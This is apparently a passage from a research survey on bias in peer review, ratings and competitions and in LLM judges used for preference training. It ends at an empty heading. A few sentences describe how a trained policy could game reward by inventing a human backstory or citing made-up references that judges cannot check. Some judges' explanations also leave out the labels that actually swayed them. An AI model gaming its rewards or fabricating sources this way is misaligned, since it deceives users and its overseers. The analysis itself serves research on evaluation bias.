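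The conference accepted about 60% of submissions. If it had used only the scores from reviewers who saw names, students would have been 12 percentage points less likely than others to get in. With only the blind scores, the difference would have been 1 point. The gap between universities would have been about the same under either system. But if the conference had accepted only 30% of submissions, blind review would have cut that gap from 17 points to 7.

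Seeing authors' names didn't help reviewers predict which papers would do well. A paper that ranked 10 percentile points higher on either blind or non-blind scores ranked about 2.6 points higher in citations. For publication, weighted by the journal's impact factor, the figures were 2.2 points for blind scores and 1.8 for non-blind scores, which isn't a significant difference. Uchida concludes that choosing papers by blind scores would not lower their average citations by more than about 5. A loss that large would still matter to some organizers, since the average submission had only 26 citations.

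The names could have helped a lot, because the reviews were very noisy. Scores from two blind reviewers of the same paper had a correlation of only 0.23, so about 63% of the variation in their average was noise. In Heesen's model, an editor with reviews this unreliable should rely heavily on what is known about the author.

Authors' characteristics slightly improved the prediction of citations. The blind scores explained about 7% of the variation in papers' citation ranks. Adding a prediction based on the applicant's student status, university and gender, and the senior researcher's gender, raised this to 8%. Adding the other two reviewers' scores raised it to 10%. Those reviewers had seen the names, but their scores were no more predictive than the blind ones, so most of the gain probably came from having more reviews. This supports the suggestion in the reply to Heesen that an editor can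 add reviewers instead of using reputations.

### Accurate and mistaken inferences

Seeing an author's name can change reviewers' scores without changing how well those scores predict citations, if the name's good and bad effects roughly cancel. A reviewer may correctly infer something from the name but also hold a mistaken belief about the author's group. Uchida needed to know what reviewers believed to separate these effects.

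She returned to the conference in late 2024, after it had adopted blind review. After reviewers finished their blind reviews, the organizers asked them to review two more submissions with the names visible. The reviewers predicted whether each paper would be online and published five years later, and how many citations it would have. They also rated how engaging the talk would be, how much the author would benefit from giving it, and how much the conference would benefit from having the authors there.

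Uchida then split the score gaps from the first experiment into parts. She first compared papers with similar content, using the blind scores to measure content because the names could not have affected them directly. A single blind score is noisy, so she corrected for the noise with the other blind reviewer's score. Among these papers, she compared how each group's papers turned out with how reviewers expected them to turn out, and estimated how much each expectation affected scores.

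For example, reviewers predicted that students' papers would have about 5.1 fewer citations than other applicants' papers with similar content, but the actual difference was about 0.5. Each expected citation raised a score by about 0.01 points, so the accurate part of this belief lowered students' scores by about 0.005 points and the mistaken part lowered them by about 0.05. Uchida repeated this calculation for the other outcomes and added up the results. In the table, a negative number means a lower score for students or for applicants from lower-ranked universities.

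| Source of the gap | Students | Lower-ranked universities |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the submission | −0.17 | −0.54 |
| Accurate inference about quality | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Mistaken beliefs about quality | −0.13 | +0.06 |
| Other aims | −0.33 | +0.25 |
| Unexplained | +0.10 | −0.49 |
| Total | −0.45 | −0.73 |

The totals are slightly smaller than the gaps in the earlier table because they allow for the applicant's other characteristics.

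Accurately inferring quality from student status would, if anything, have helped students, whose papers were about 8 percentage points more likely to appear in a journal than other papers with similar content. The largest part of the student gap came from aims other than judging quality, mainly the expectation that students would give less engaging talks. A conference may reasonably care how engaging its talks are, but a developer who used the scores to train a model to recognize good research would be contaminating the training data with guesses about who speaks well.

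A university's rank, by contrast, did predict citations. Papers from lower-ranked universities had about 12 fewer citations on average, but the difference fell to about 2 and was no longer significant when Uchida compared papers with similar content. Most of the information in a university's rank was already visible in the paper's summary, so a reviewer who marked the paper down for its weaknesses and again for its university would be counting the same evidence twice. Without the blind scores, Uchida would have attributed 0.19 points of the gap to accurate inference. A simple comparison of citations for famous and unknown authors can therefore make reviewers' favoritism look more justified than it is.

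The split is much less certain than the basic finding that names change scores. In the abstract of her paper, Uchida attributes the gap between universities to "residual drivers such as animus", but the 90% confidence interval for the unexplained part runs from −0.95 to 0.07, which includes zero. The unexplained part could also include anything the method failed to measure. In CEPR's *What hiding applicant names reveals about discrimination in evaluations* (2025), she attributes the whole student gap to mistaken beliefs and other aims, though only the estimate for other aims is clearly different from zero. The method also compares beliefs about papers submitted in 2024 with the outcomes of papers submitted in 2019, which requires assuming that reviewers' beliefs and the field had not changed much.

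### Noise and bias at a second conference

Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about prediction in their field study, *Single- vs. double-blind review*, but found a less consistent pattern of bias. They studied 530 abstracts of 600 words submitted to the 2018 meeting of the Society for Judgment and Decision Making. Each abstract received at least three reviews with the authors' names visible and three with them hidden.

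Pleskac and colleagues found that the two systems agreed on only 40% of the top submissions. If "top" means the 108 submissions that could become talks, the systems shared about 43 of them, compared with about 22 expected by chance. Two groups of reviewers working under the same rules would also have disagreed a lot, so the other 60% can't all be attributed to seeing names. In Uchida's experiment, 30% of the papers accepted on the scores of reviewers who saw names would have been rejected on the blind scores. She attributes about 25 of those 30 percentage points to individual reviewers' reactions to particular papers.

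In INFORMS's *Does Hiding Author Names Make Science Fairer?* (2025), Pleskac calls the variation between reviewers "by far the strongest effect we saw." Santa Fe Institute's *Equity and Fairness of Single- versus Double-Blind Review* describes a proposal from the same research to identify good submissions by double-blind review and then choose among them by lottery. Luck already decides much of the outcome, and a lottery would make that explicit. This luck also makes pairs of accepted and rejected papers with similar scores poor training data, even if reviewers never see a name.

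Reviewers who saw names favored papers with senior coauthors and rated Asian first authors lower than white ones. Unlike the reviewers at Cosyne, they also favored first authors who were doctoral students. Male first authors got slightly higher ratings than female ones whether or not reviewers saw names, and the difference was larger when names were hidden. But the top 108 papers by blind ratings would have included 39 with female first authors, compared with 35 when reviewers saw names, and 29 with Asian first authors, compared with 19.

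These differences are not robust. Pleskac and colleagues tested many characteristics, and after correcting for the number of tests, hiding names did not significantly change the differences by gender, race or coauthors' seniority. The result for institutional prestige agrees better with Uchida's. When names were visible, ratings were 0.27 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation increase in the prestige of the first author's institution. Hiding names reduced this difference by 0.08, or about 31%. The reduction was smaller and less certain after accounting for the authors' other characteristics.

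Score gaps between groups can remain when names are hidden, because authors differ in what they write about and how. Kolev, Fuentes-Medel and Murray, in *Is Blinded Review Enough?*, studied blinded reviews of research proposals submitted to the Gates Foundation from 2008 to 2017. Women received significantly lower scores, and neither the proposals' topics nor earlier measures of the applicants' quality explained the gap. The gap was no longer significant after the researchers accounted for the text of the titles and descriptions. A reward model trained on these scores could therefore learn to favor men's typical wording, even if the proposals it was trained on had no names.

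By March 2025, 276 of the 530 conference submissions had appeared in journals. Pleskac and colleagues used both kinds of rating together to predict this and other outcomes, so each coefficient measures what one rating adds to the other. Brackets give 95% credible intervals.

| Outcome | Ratings with names visible | Ratings with names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | 0.18 (−0.05 to 0.41) | 0.37 (0.13 to 0.60) |
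| Journal's impact factor | 0.20 (0.00 to 0.41) | 0.13 (−0.08 to 0.34) |
| Poster quality | 0.18 (0.06 to 0.29) | 0.16 (0.03 to 0.29) |
| Talk quality | 0.05 (−0.09 to 0.19) | −0.02 (−0.14 to 0.11) |

The intervals overlap in every row, so neither system was clearly better. The failure to predict talk quality is less serious than it looks, because only submissions that had already scored well became talks, and differences among them are harder to predict than differences between good and bad submissions.

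### When later success depends on names too

Both studies measure the accuracy of reviewers' scores mainly by citations and publication, which may also depend on the authors' names. If the same authors' names raise both citations and reviewers' scores, reviewers who see names will look more accurate than they are.

A small example shows how this happens. Suppose that quality q and prestige s are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1. A blind reviewer's score is q plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a reviewer who sees the name adds 0.3s. The paper's later citations, on a suitable scale, equal q + 0.3s plus separate noise of the same size. The correlations are:

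| | With true quality | With citations |
|---|---|---|
| Blind score | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Score with name visible | 0.69 | 0.52 |

The blind reviewer judges quality better, but the reviewer who sees names predicts citations better because the same names sway the people who cite the paper. This kind of bias would strengthen Uchida's main conclusion. The reviewers who saw names had an unfair advantage in predicting citations and still did no better, so the blind scores may have tracked quality slightly more closely. This argument assumes that citations favor the same people as reviewers do, which is plausible for researchers at top universities but less clear for students, whose papers usually also list a senior researcher.

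Biased citations would also distort Uchida's split. If a reviewer correctly predicts that other people will overlook a good paper from an obscure university, the split would count this as accurate inference about the paper's quality. Uchida tested this by raising the citation counts of lower-scoring groups, by 20% according to her text and by 10 percentage points according to a table note. The part of the student gap due to mistaken beliefs grew from 0.13 to 0.16 points.

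The problem is more serious for gender. Papers by female applicants had about 11 fewer citations than papers by male applicants with similar content, while reviewers expected a difference of only about 1. Citation counts alone can't show whether this gap reflects quality or bias against women. If it reflects quality, the reviewers were too generous to women and lower scores for women would be accurate inference, but if it reflects bias, lower scores would copy that bias.

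The comparison may also be biased in favor of the blind scores. Cosyne gave them twice as much weight as the non-blind scores when it chose papers, so if presenting there brings citations, the blind scores partly caused the citations they predicted. Uchida estimates that acceptance added less than one citation, but the standard error is about 13, so a substantial effect is possible. A better check is to look only at the 417 papers on which the two kinds of score agreed about acceptance. The two kinds predicted citations about equally well for those papers too.

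In the study by Pleskac and colleagues, ratings with names visible had a larger coefficient for a journal's impact factor than ratings with names hidden, as one would expect if leading journals also favor prestigious authors. But the difference was well within the margin of error, and Uchida's results for journals pointed slightly the other way. The ratings of talks and posters could be biased in the same way, since judges could see who was speaking and could learn who had written the posters.

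A cleaner measure would be one that the author's name can't affect. Another blind reviewer's score comes close, but it covers only the same short summary, so it can't show whether an author's reputation correctly predicted how well they would carry out the rest of the study. Researchers could instead remove the names from finished papers and ask new experts to rate them, although the experts would recognize some of the best-known work. For experimental papers, researchers could repeat a random sample of the studies to see whether the results hold up. The sample should be random because scientists may be more likely to repeat famous studies. These measures cost far more than counting citations, but a developer could use them on a few hundred papers to check a much larger set of cheap labels.

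Researchers need to know who the authors were to correct biased scores or citations. *Bias Is Not Color Blind* reports experiments, also described by the University of Amsterdam (2025), in which hiring managers could look up candidates' gender or race to correct for biased evaluations. More than half of the participants chose not to look, while only 30% avoided information about situational biases, such as the time of day a test was taken. Those who avoided information were more worried about their image. Developers can hide names from raters but keep them on file to measure and correct bias.

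## Experiments on source labels, earlier ratings and order

Raters who never see an author's name may still see other people's votes, judge one candidate before hearing the rest, or read that a machine made the work. Researchers can randomly vary the votes, the order or the label without changing the work, as they do with names.

### Earlier ratings

People who can see others' choices tend to follow them, which researchers call herding. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, set up a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest entered one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads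 in each world, so its popularity developed independently in all eight.

In every world, downloads were more concentrated on a few songs than they were among visitors who couldn't see the counts, and different songs became popular in different worlds. Salganik and colleagues measured each song's quality by those visitors' choices. By that measure, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. In a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of downloads, downloads were even more concentrated and a song's popularity varied more between worlds. That list also put popular songs where visitors would see them first, so some of the increase may come from position.

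In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts inverted the displayed popularity of the songs in a similar market with 12,207 participants, and for most songs the false popularity became real. The downloads don't show that anyone's opinion of a song changed, because participants chose which songs to play and high counts may have just attracted more listeners.

Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor randomly manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments on a news site over five months, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment* (2013). A single artificial upvote made positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25% on average, according to the abstract in The Living Library's *Social influence bias*. Artificial downvotes had no such lasting effect, because other users corrected them. Even if early votes are too high as often as they are too low,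 this asymmetry can bias final ratings upward, because users correct the low scores and build on the high ones.

Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, describes the result as path dependence, meaning a comment's score depends partly on which votes came first. An early vote changes the score the next reader sees. That reader's vote then becomes part of the score, so the early vote can influence people who arrive much later.

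A simple model shows how strong this feedback can be. Suppose each reader judges a comment independently half the time and otherwise copies the vote of a randomly chosen earlier reader. Half of all independent judgments are upvotes. If the first vote is an artificial upvote, the comment will have an average of about 55.6 upvotes after 100 votes, compared with 50.5 without copying. The effect fades slowly, and after 1,000 votes, upvotes still make up an average of 51.8% of the total, compared with 50.05% without copying.

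Copying makes votes less informative even without tampering, because each vote partly repeats earlier ones. In this model, the share of upvotes among 100 visible votes varies as much as it would among 19 independent votes. Visible votes can also make raters seem to agree more than they do. Salganik and colleagues note that the more people know about others' choices, the more they appear to share a taste, even though another run of the same market would produce different hits.

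More votes on the same comment therefore help less than a developer might expect, but votes on more comments can help a lot, as long as good early votes fall on comments at random. If early readers favor a famous author instead, herding can lead later readers to rate that author's comments higher too, even if they have never heard of the author.

*Culling the herd* (2016), a randomized experiment with likes on a video-on-demand service, suggests that ratings may be less open to herding when customers have enough outside information about a product's quality. People can look up reviews of a film before they rate it, but they can't do that for a new comment or a chatbot's reply.

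Earlier ratings are part of the setting, since they can vary while the comment and its author stay the same. A policy usually can't control who votes first, so it has little opportunity to exploit herding. Developers can prevent herding among their own raters by hiding the score from each person until they have voted, but they can't do this for votes they collect from a public forum.

### Order of performance

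The Queen Elisabeth piano competition in Belgium provides a natural experiment on order. Its twelve finalists play two per evening, in an order drawn by lot before the competition starts. Flôres and Ginsburgh reported in *The Queen Elisabeth Musical Competition* (1996) that a finalist's rank depended on the day of the performance. Ginsburgh (2003), in *Awards, Success and Aesthetic Quality in the Arts*, describes later work on the 132 finalists of eleven competitions between 1952 and 1991. Pianists who played on the first evening, or first on any evening, were less likely to finish near the top.

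One possible reason is that finalists play a concerto composed for the competition, which the jurors have never heard. The jurors may become less severe as they get used to the music.

Ginsburgh and van Ours (2002), in *Expert opinion and compensation*, also used the draw to study whether a high rank advances a pianist's career. Better pianists would probably rank higher and have better careers anyway, so comparing careers by rank can't isolate the effect of rank. The draw affects rank but is unrelated to talent. If pianists who draw places that tend to raise rank later do better, the rank itself has probably helped them. This is an instrumental-variable analysis, which uses only the variation in rank that comes from a source unrelated to talent.

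By this method, finishing one place higher raised a pianist's later rating from music critics by about 2.4 points on a scale from 0 to 48 and made the pianist's recordings more likely to appear in catalogs. But the analysis used gender as well as order to predict rank, and record companies may treat men and women differently whatever their rank. The 2.4-point estimate was also larger than the 1.5 points from a simple comparison, although removing the influence of talent should have made it smaller. The margins of error are wide enough for chance to explain the difference.

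If the effect is real, a lucky draw raised some pianists' ranks, and those higher ranks raised critics' opinions of them years later. So the critics' ratings aren't an independent check on the jury's decisions, just as later citations aren't an independent check on the Nobel committees' decisions.

Antipov and Pokryshevskaya (2017), in *Order effects in the results of song contests*, found a similar pattern at New Wave, a pop contest whose judges hold up a score right after each performance. On a scale from 0 for last place to 100 for first, singers who performed last could expect to rank about 19 points higher than those who performed first. Order explained only about 3.5% of the variation in ranks. The effect was no weaker on the second and third days, when the judges already knew the singers, so unfamiliarity doesn't seem to explain it.

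The evidence from Eurovision is weaker. Among 101 entries in the finals from 2009 to 2012, later songs did better with television viewers (one-tailed p = 0.02), but the result for professional juries wasn't significant at the 5% level (p = 0.08). The two groups didn't differ significantly. Singers who perform later may also try harder after watching their rivals, in which case some of the difference would reflect better performances.

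The order in which raters see or hear the work can also affect their ratings. Every juror at a concert hears the pianists in the same order, so a larger jury wouldn't remove this effect. A developer can give each rater the texts in a different random order, which makes the effect roughly cancel out. Antipov and Pokryshevskaya similarly suggest that Eurovision singers could perform at the dress rehearsal, which the juries score, in the reverse of the order that viewers see.

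### Longer reviews

Length is a feature of the work, so a policy can change it directly. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) tested its effect on human judgment at NeurIPS 2022. They took ten reviews of ten papers and padded each one without adding anything useful, by repeating the summary in other sections, copying in the paper's abstract and writing out answers that the reviewer had already given by ticking a box. This raised the average length from 268 words to 755.

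They then randomly assigned 458 reviewers and meta-reviewers, who oversee other reviewers, to rate either an original review or a padded one. None of them had handled the paper at the conference. The padded reviews scored 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale. On separate five-point scales, padding raised scores by 0.83 points for covering all the required aspects, 0.37 for being constructive, 0.31 for supporting claims and 0.25 for understanding the paper. As in the experiment with Vernon Smith's name, scoring each criterion separately didn't remove the bias.

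When one evaluator read the padded version and another read the original, the padded version got the higher score about 64% of the time, counting ties as half. In the Bradley-Terry formula, that corresponds to a reward about 0.58 points higher. The effect might be smaller if the same person compared the two versions side by side, because the repetition would be easier to notice, but raters who compare different answers from a model don't have an unpadded version of each answer to check against.

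The NeurIPS study also found a bias from raters' self-interest. Authors rated reviews that recommended rejecting their papers 1.4 points lower than reviews that recommended accepting them. Goldberg and colleagues controlled for the reviews' length and for other people's ratings of their quality, but the recommendations were not randomly assigned, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence on length. Chatbot users are in a similar position when they rate a reply that criticizes their work.

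### Labels that say a machine made the work

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans, reports the largest set of experiments on labels that say whether a person or an AI made a work. In 16 preregistered experiments, 27,491 participants read creative writing and were told it came from a human author, an AI model, or a person with AI help. Believing that AI was involved lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. Describing the AI in more human terms, or as a collaborator, didn't reliably reduce the penalty. The experiments ended in June 2024, and attitudes may have changed since.

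Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found no reliable penalty for AI labels. Each person read one of two 200-word stories, both written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a label naming a human author, a label naming Claude, or no label. Among the 254 participants in the analysis, the average ratings on a seven-point scale were 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label.

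These results conflict less than they seem to. The AI label lowered the average by 0.20 points, or about 4%, compared with the human label. The published averages imply a 95% interval from 0.24 points in favor of the AI label to 0.64 points against it, and a 6.2% penalty is well within that range. But the unlabeled stories had the lowest average, so the experiment gives no evidence that an AI label is worse than no label. Participants who disliked AI were less willing to recommend the story when it had the AI label, while those who liked AI showed little or no such penalty.

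The label had a much clearer effect on how long people thought the story had taken to write. Their typical estimate was 148 minutes with the human label and 6 minutes with the AI label. People who gave longer estimates also enjoyed the story more, although their enjoyment may have raised their estimates.

The effect of a label also depends on how people's judgment is measured. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people a short story labeled as written by a human or by AI. The AI label lowered their ratings of the content, but not the time they spent reading the story or the amount they would pay to finish it. A reward based on reading time might therefore contain less of this bias than one based on ratings.

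A meta-analysis by De Rooij, *Bias against artificial intelligence in visual art* (2025), combined experiments published between 2017 and 2024. Labeling a work as AI-made had a moderate negative effect on judgments of its meaning and small negative effects on perception and emotional response. The size of the bias depended on the viewers' age and the style of the art. Results varied so much that De Rooij doubts the bias is a fixed feature of how people see art.

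In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial story in 99 styles, and asked GPT-4 to write its own version of each. They then gave 556 people and 13 AI models the same task, choosing which of two passages better matched the intended style.

| Labels | People who chose GPT-4's version | AI judges that chose GPT-4's version |
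|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels changed people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the AI judges' choices by 34.3. Each swap moves the human label from one passage to the other, so the label's advantage is about half the change. In the Bradley-Terry formula, that advantage equals about 0.28 points of reward with people and 0.72 with the AI judges.

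Some of the effect on people may be ordinary status bias, because the human label also named Queneau, a famous author. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with neutral labels, and with one that credited "an award-winning AI", but only on AI judges. Those judges' bias remained about as large.

One exercise required a text without the letter "e", and GPT-4's version broke the rule nine times. AI judges chose it in 11 of 38 trials when the labels were correct and in 23 of 36 when the labels were swapped and it was presented as human. People chose it less often with the human label (6 of 33) than with the correct one (12 of 31), although the groups are too small to be sure of the difference. This fits the idea that people rely less on reputation when they can check the work, but the AI judges relied on the label even though counting letters would have shown that the text broke the rule.

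Haverals and Martin suggest that the models absorbed the bias from human culture during training, including from the preferences used to align them. Their experiment doesn't test this explanation. All 13 models had learned from human writing as well as from any preference data, so separating the two sources would require comparing versions of the same model before and after preference training.

Some people prefer human-made art because they value the effort or experience behind it, so their preference isn't necessarily a mistake. It is still a problem for a developer who wants a model to learn style from their choices, because changing a work's label changes those choices even though its style is the same.

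### The model's own identity

In these experiments, an AI model's identity acts as a reputational factor, much like an author's name. It matters when a rater compares AI work with human work, or knows which company's model wrote each answer and thinks better of one company. It makes little difference when the rater knows only that AI wrote both answers, because the label applies equally to both.

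Who wrote a text also matters when raters have to guess. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites evidence that people trust AI-written content less in settings where they believe AI and human writing are mixed. A policy can change whether its writing seems to come from an AI, so training can reward it for seeming human.

Readers do pick up signs of AI writing, though not very accurately. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), five admissions officers gave 460 ratings to 100 unlabeled essays, half of them written by AI. Most of the officers could tell the two kinds apart, but imperfectly. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), judges compared texts by writers who had seen a warning about AI detection with texts by writers who hadn't. They picked the warned writer's text as the human one in 54% of 1,999 comparisons. The effect is small, but it suggests that writers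 can make a text seem more human when they have a reason to.

Readers may not penalize AI involvement they don't know about. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) found no general penalty for unlabeled posts that AI had altered. Richer prompts made the posts seem more trustworthy and transparent, but also made the AI easier to detect. A model rewarded by readers who dislike AI might therefore face a trade-off between seeming trustworthy and transparent and keeping the AI hard to detect.

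Sounding human and writing well can also go together. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants found the AI-written text easier to read in about 70% of pairs, but tended to assume that the more readable text was the human one. A policy could seem more human to such readers by writing more clearly, which would improve its answers. It could also seem more human by inventing a childhood memory, which would raise its reward without improving the answer.

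## Audits of AI judges shown names and affiliations

In Haverals and Martin's experiment, authorship labels swayed AI judges more than they swayed people. Developers increasingly use such judges in place of human raters, and *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) describes them as standard in alignment and preference learning. AI judges learn from human writing, in which people often defer to famous people and institutions. If the judges pick up that deference, it can affect a reward even when no person rates the outputs.

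Researchers test for this bias by borrowing a method from hiring studies, in which economists send employers identical résumés under different names and compare the responses. An employer would notice receiving the same résumé many times, but a language model keeps no memory between separate requests, so researchers can show it the same paper thousands of times and change only the author.

### Ten papers under 40 names

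*Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this method on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The researchers took ten recent articles from a leading science journal and replaced the real authors with one of 40 invented names, chosen to suggest the author's gender and race, and one of four universities: Harvard, Stanford, and two much less prestigious universities in the same states. They had the model act as both a journal editor and a specialist reviewer, and collected 402,500 responses.

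Papers from the less prestigious universities got quality scores about 1.0% lower from the editor and 0.6% lower from the reviewer. The reviewer recommended rejecting 7.2% of them instead of 6.7%, a difference that was barely significant (p = 0.045). The editor's penalty was 0.5% in the physical sciences, 1.1% in biology and 1.7% in the social sciences. This order fits the idea that reputation matters more where quality is harder to check, but each field had only three or four papers.

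Gender and race had even smaller effects on average. But being a woman raised the chance of a rejection recommendation by 1.6 percentage points more at the less prestigious universities than at Harvard and Stanford.

Howell and colleagues give more prominence to the finding that naming an author lowered the reviewer's rejection rate by 1.7 percentage points, or about a quarter. Prestige can't explain most of this drop, because the estimates imply that even authors at the less prestigious universities were rejected less often than unnamed ones. The finding is also less precise than the size of the study suggests, since only 500 of the reviewer's decisions were about papers with no named author. At a rejection rate of 8%, a figure based on 500 decisions can have a standard error of up to 1.2 percentage points.

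To look for the source of the prestige effect, the researchers had another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, generate 8,000 CVs for the same names, fields and universities. It gave academics at Harvard and Stanford more publications and citations, and tenure far more often. In reality, tenure is more common at less research-intensive institutions. The model also gave tenure to 31% of the women and 55% of the men, compared with 41% and 54% in national data.

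These CVs show what GPT-4.1 nano associates with people at famous universities, but that model didn't review the papers. The CVs also had a large gender gap, while GPT-4o-mini's reviews had none of similar size, so a model's associations about careers may have little effect on its verdicts.

### Affiliation, country and journal

The prestige effect also appears in models other than GPT-4o-mini. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 252 ICLR submissions, showing each paper with affiliations from eight highly ranked universities and eight lower-ranked ones. They recorded each model's whole-number rating. For most models, they also calculated an expected rating, which weights each possible rating by the probability the model assigned to it. The table shows how often each kind of university got the higher rating for the same accepted paper.

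| Model and type of rating | Highly ranked | Lower-ranked | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B, whole-number | 4.3% | 1.5% | 94.2% |
| Ministral 8B, expected | 68.6% | 26.6% | 4.8% |
| QwQ 32B, whole-number | 22.7% | 9.8% | 67.5% |
| QwQ 32B, expected | 49.8% | 29.6% | 20.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, whole-number | 1.7% | 1.1% | 97.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, expected | 56.8% | 27.7% | 15.5% |

Macharla Vasu and colleagues conclude that the expected ratings reveal a stronger, hidden bias, but these ratings mostly break ties, sometimes by only a hundredth of a point. With ties excluded, Ministral 8B favored the highly ranked university in 74% of comparisons with whole-number ratings and 72% with expected ratings. Across the models, neither type of rating was consistently more lopsided. Small differences can still matter in training because best-of-16 selection keeps the highest-scoring output, however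 narrow its lead.

In simulated decisions by Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, adding a highly ranked university to an unsigned paper turned 16.7% of rejections into acceptances, while adding a lower-ranked one turned 10.3%. Only the difference of about 6 points is evidence of a prestige effect. All nine models also tended to give higher ratings when the author had 100 publications in top venues than when the author had none.

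Some of the lower-ranked universities were in Ethiopia, Nigeria, Vietnam and Zimbabwe, and the authors' names matched the country, so this audit can't fully separate prestige from nationality. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache, 2026) tried to separate prestige from location by having four models score applicants from 0 to 10 for opportunities such as jobs, loans and grants. It compared prestigious and less prestigious universities in both the United States and Latin America. Prestige raised the score by about 0.19 points and a US location by about 0.13. Whether the applicant's name was Anglo, Latino or Arabic made no significant difference.

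The journal mattered far more than the university. Applicants who had published in *Nature* scored 1.94 points higher than applicants who had published in a little-known journal of which Leyva-Vázquez is editor-in-chief. In the same experiment, applicants from MIT scored 0.34 points higher than applicants from the University of Guayaquil in Ecuador. Publishing in *Nature* is an achievement, so a higher score for the applicant isn't necessarily a bias. But if an AI judge gives similar weight to the journal when it scores a paper, hiding the authors but not the journal's name would leave the larger influence in place.

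In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) had four models rate 330 economics papers with no author, a leading economist's name or an invented name. All the models except Claude 3.5 Haiku rated papers higher under famous names than without names.

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found no effect of affiliation in two open models that reviewed 165 ICLR submissions. Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave average scores of 7.44 with prestigious affiliations, 7.38 with obscure ones and 7.43 with none. But these models barely distinguished good papers from bad ones. Given only the text, they gave both clearly rejected and clearly accepted papers average scores between 7.0 and 7.2, while human reviewers' averages ranged from 3.4 to 6.8. Such uniform scores left little room for a bias to show. The obscure institutions were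 also fictitious, so they had no reputation that could influence the models.

### Claimed expertise and invented references

Simply labeling an author an expert can also change an AI judge's choice. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, had six models choose between two answers to a factual question or two short stories. They attached a statement about the author to each text, then swapped the statements. With factual answers, swapping "expert" and "unknown" labels changed GPT-4o's choices by 18 percentage points, compared with 7 points for swapping "human" and "unknown." If the judge would otherwise have been evenly split, the expert label would add about 0.36 to an answer's reward under the Bradley-Terry formula.

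Labels describing a story's author as educated or uneducated had effects ranging from 8 points in GPT-4o to 74 points in Qwen3-235B, the latter equivalent to about 1.9 points of reward. Developers would not normally attach labels this crude to training data, so the results are better evidence that judges can be swayed than of how much bias ordinary training data contain. Labels for gender and ethnicity had small effects with no consistent direction.

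The labels rarely appeared in the judges' explanations. The expert label never appeared in GPT-4o's explanations, and the education labels appeared in only 13% of Qwen3-235B's explanations for the stories. A developer who looked for bias by reading the explanations would miss most of it.

A policy can claim expertise or cite authorities in its answers, even though it can't choose the labels that a developer attaches to them. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) defines authority bias as a higher score for an answer that includes references or experts' names, even if they are irrelevant or fabricated. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues that found judges vulnerable to such cues. An invented reference is easier to exploit than a famous byline because a policy can add one to any answer, and a judge that can't look it up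 may not know it is false.

### When lower status helps

AI models don't always favor people with higher status. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) had five models play a professor who receives emails asking for a paywalled article, an unpublished dataset or the professor's CV. The models granted every request in a pilot, so the researchers made them choose one requester from each group.

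GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the requester from the Global South, a group of mostly poorer countries, over one from the Global North in 75–87% of decisions. This preference was mostly due to differences in income between the countries. When the two countries were equally rich, the estimated chance of choosing the southern requester was 35% for GPT-4o, 60% for Gemini and 48% for Claude. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3n E2B, chose the southern requester only 30% and 15% of the time, and country income had little effect on their choices.

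GPT-4o chose a PhD candidate over an undergraduate, a postdoctoral researcher and a tenured professor in 1,567 of 1,568 decisions. Gemini usually did the same. Claude usually chose the PhD candidate when the request was for an article or dataset, but chose the tenured professor 73% of the time when the request was for the CV.

AlDahoul and colleagues cite a real email experiment in which people with Nigerian or Pakistani names were less likely to receive a paywalled article than people with German names. The large models reversed this pattern, but their choices reflect who seems to need help, not whose work is better. A model that favors poorer researchers here might still favor researchers from Harvard when it reviews a paper, so developers have to audit a judge on the question they will ask it.

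Information about the author can also change how a model interprets the text it is judging. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) measured how much four models agreed with 4,800 statements on social and political topics. Agreement fell for all four when the prompt described the author as "a person from China." The largest drop, about 6 percentage points, was in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, so this doesn't look like homophily.

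In one case, DeepSeek's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% to 0% when it was told the author was Chinese. Its stated reason was that a Chinese person should be expected to oppose independence. It was judging whether the opinion suited the author rather than judging the argument.

### Newer models and human reviewers

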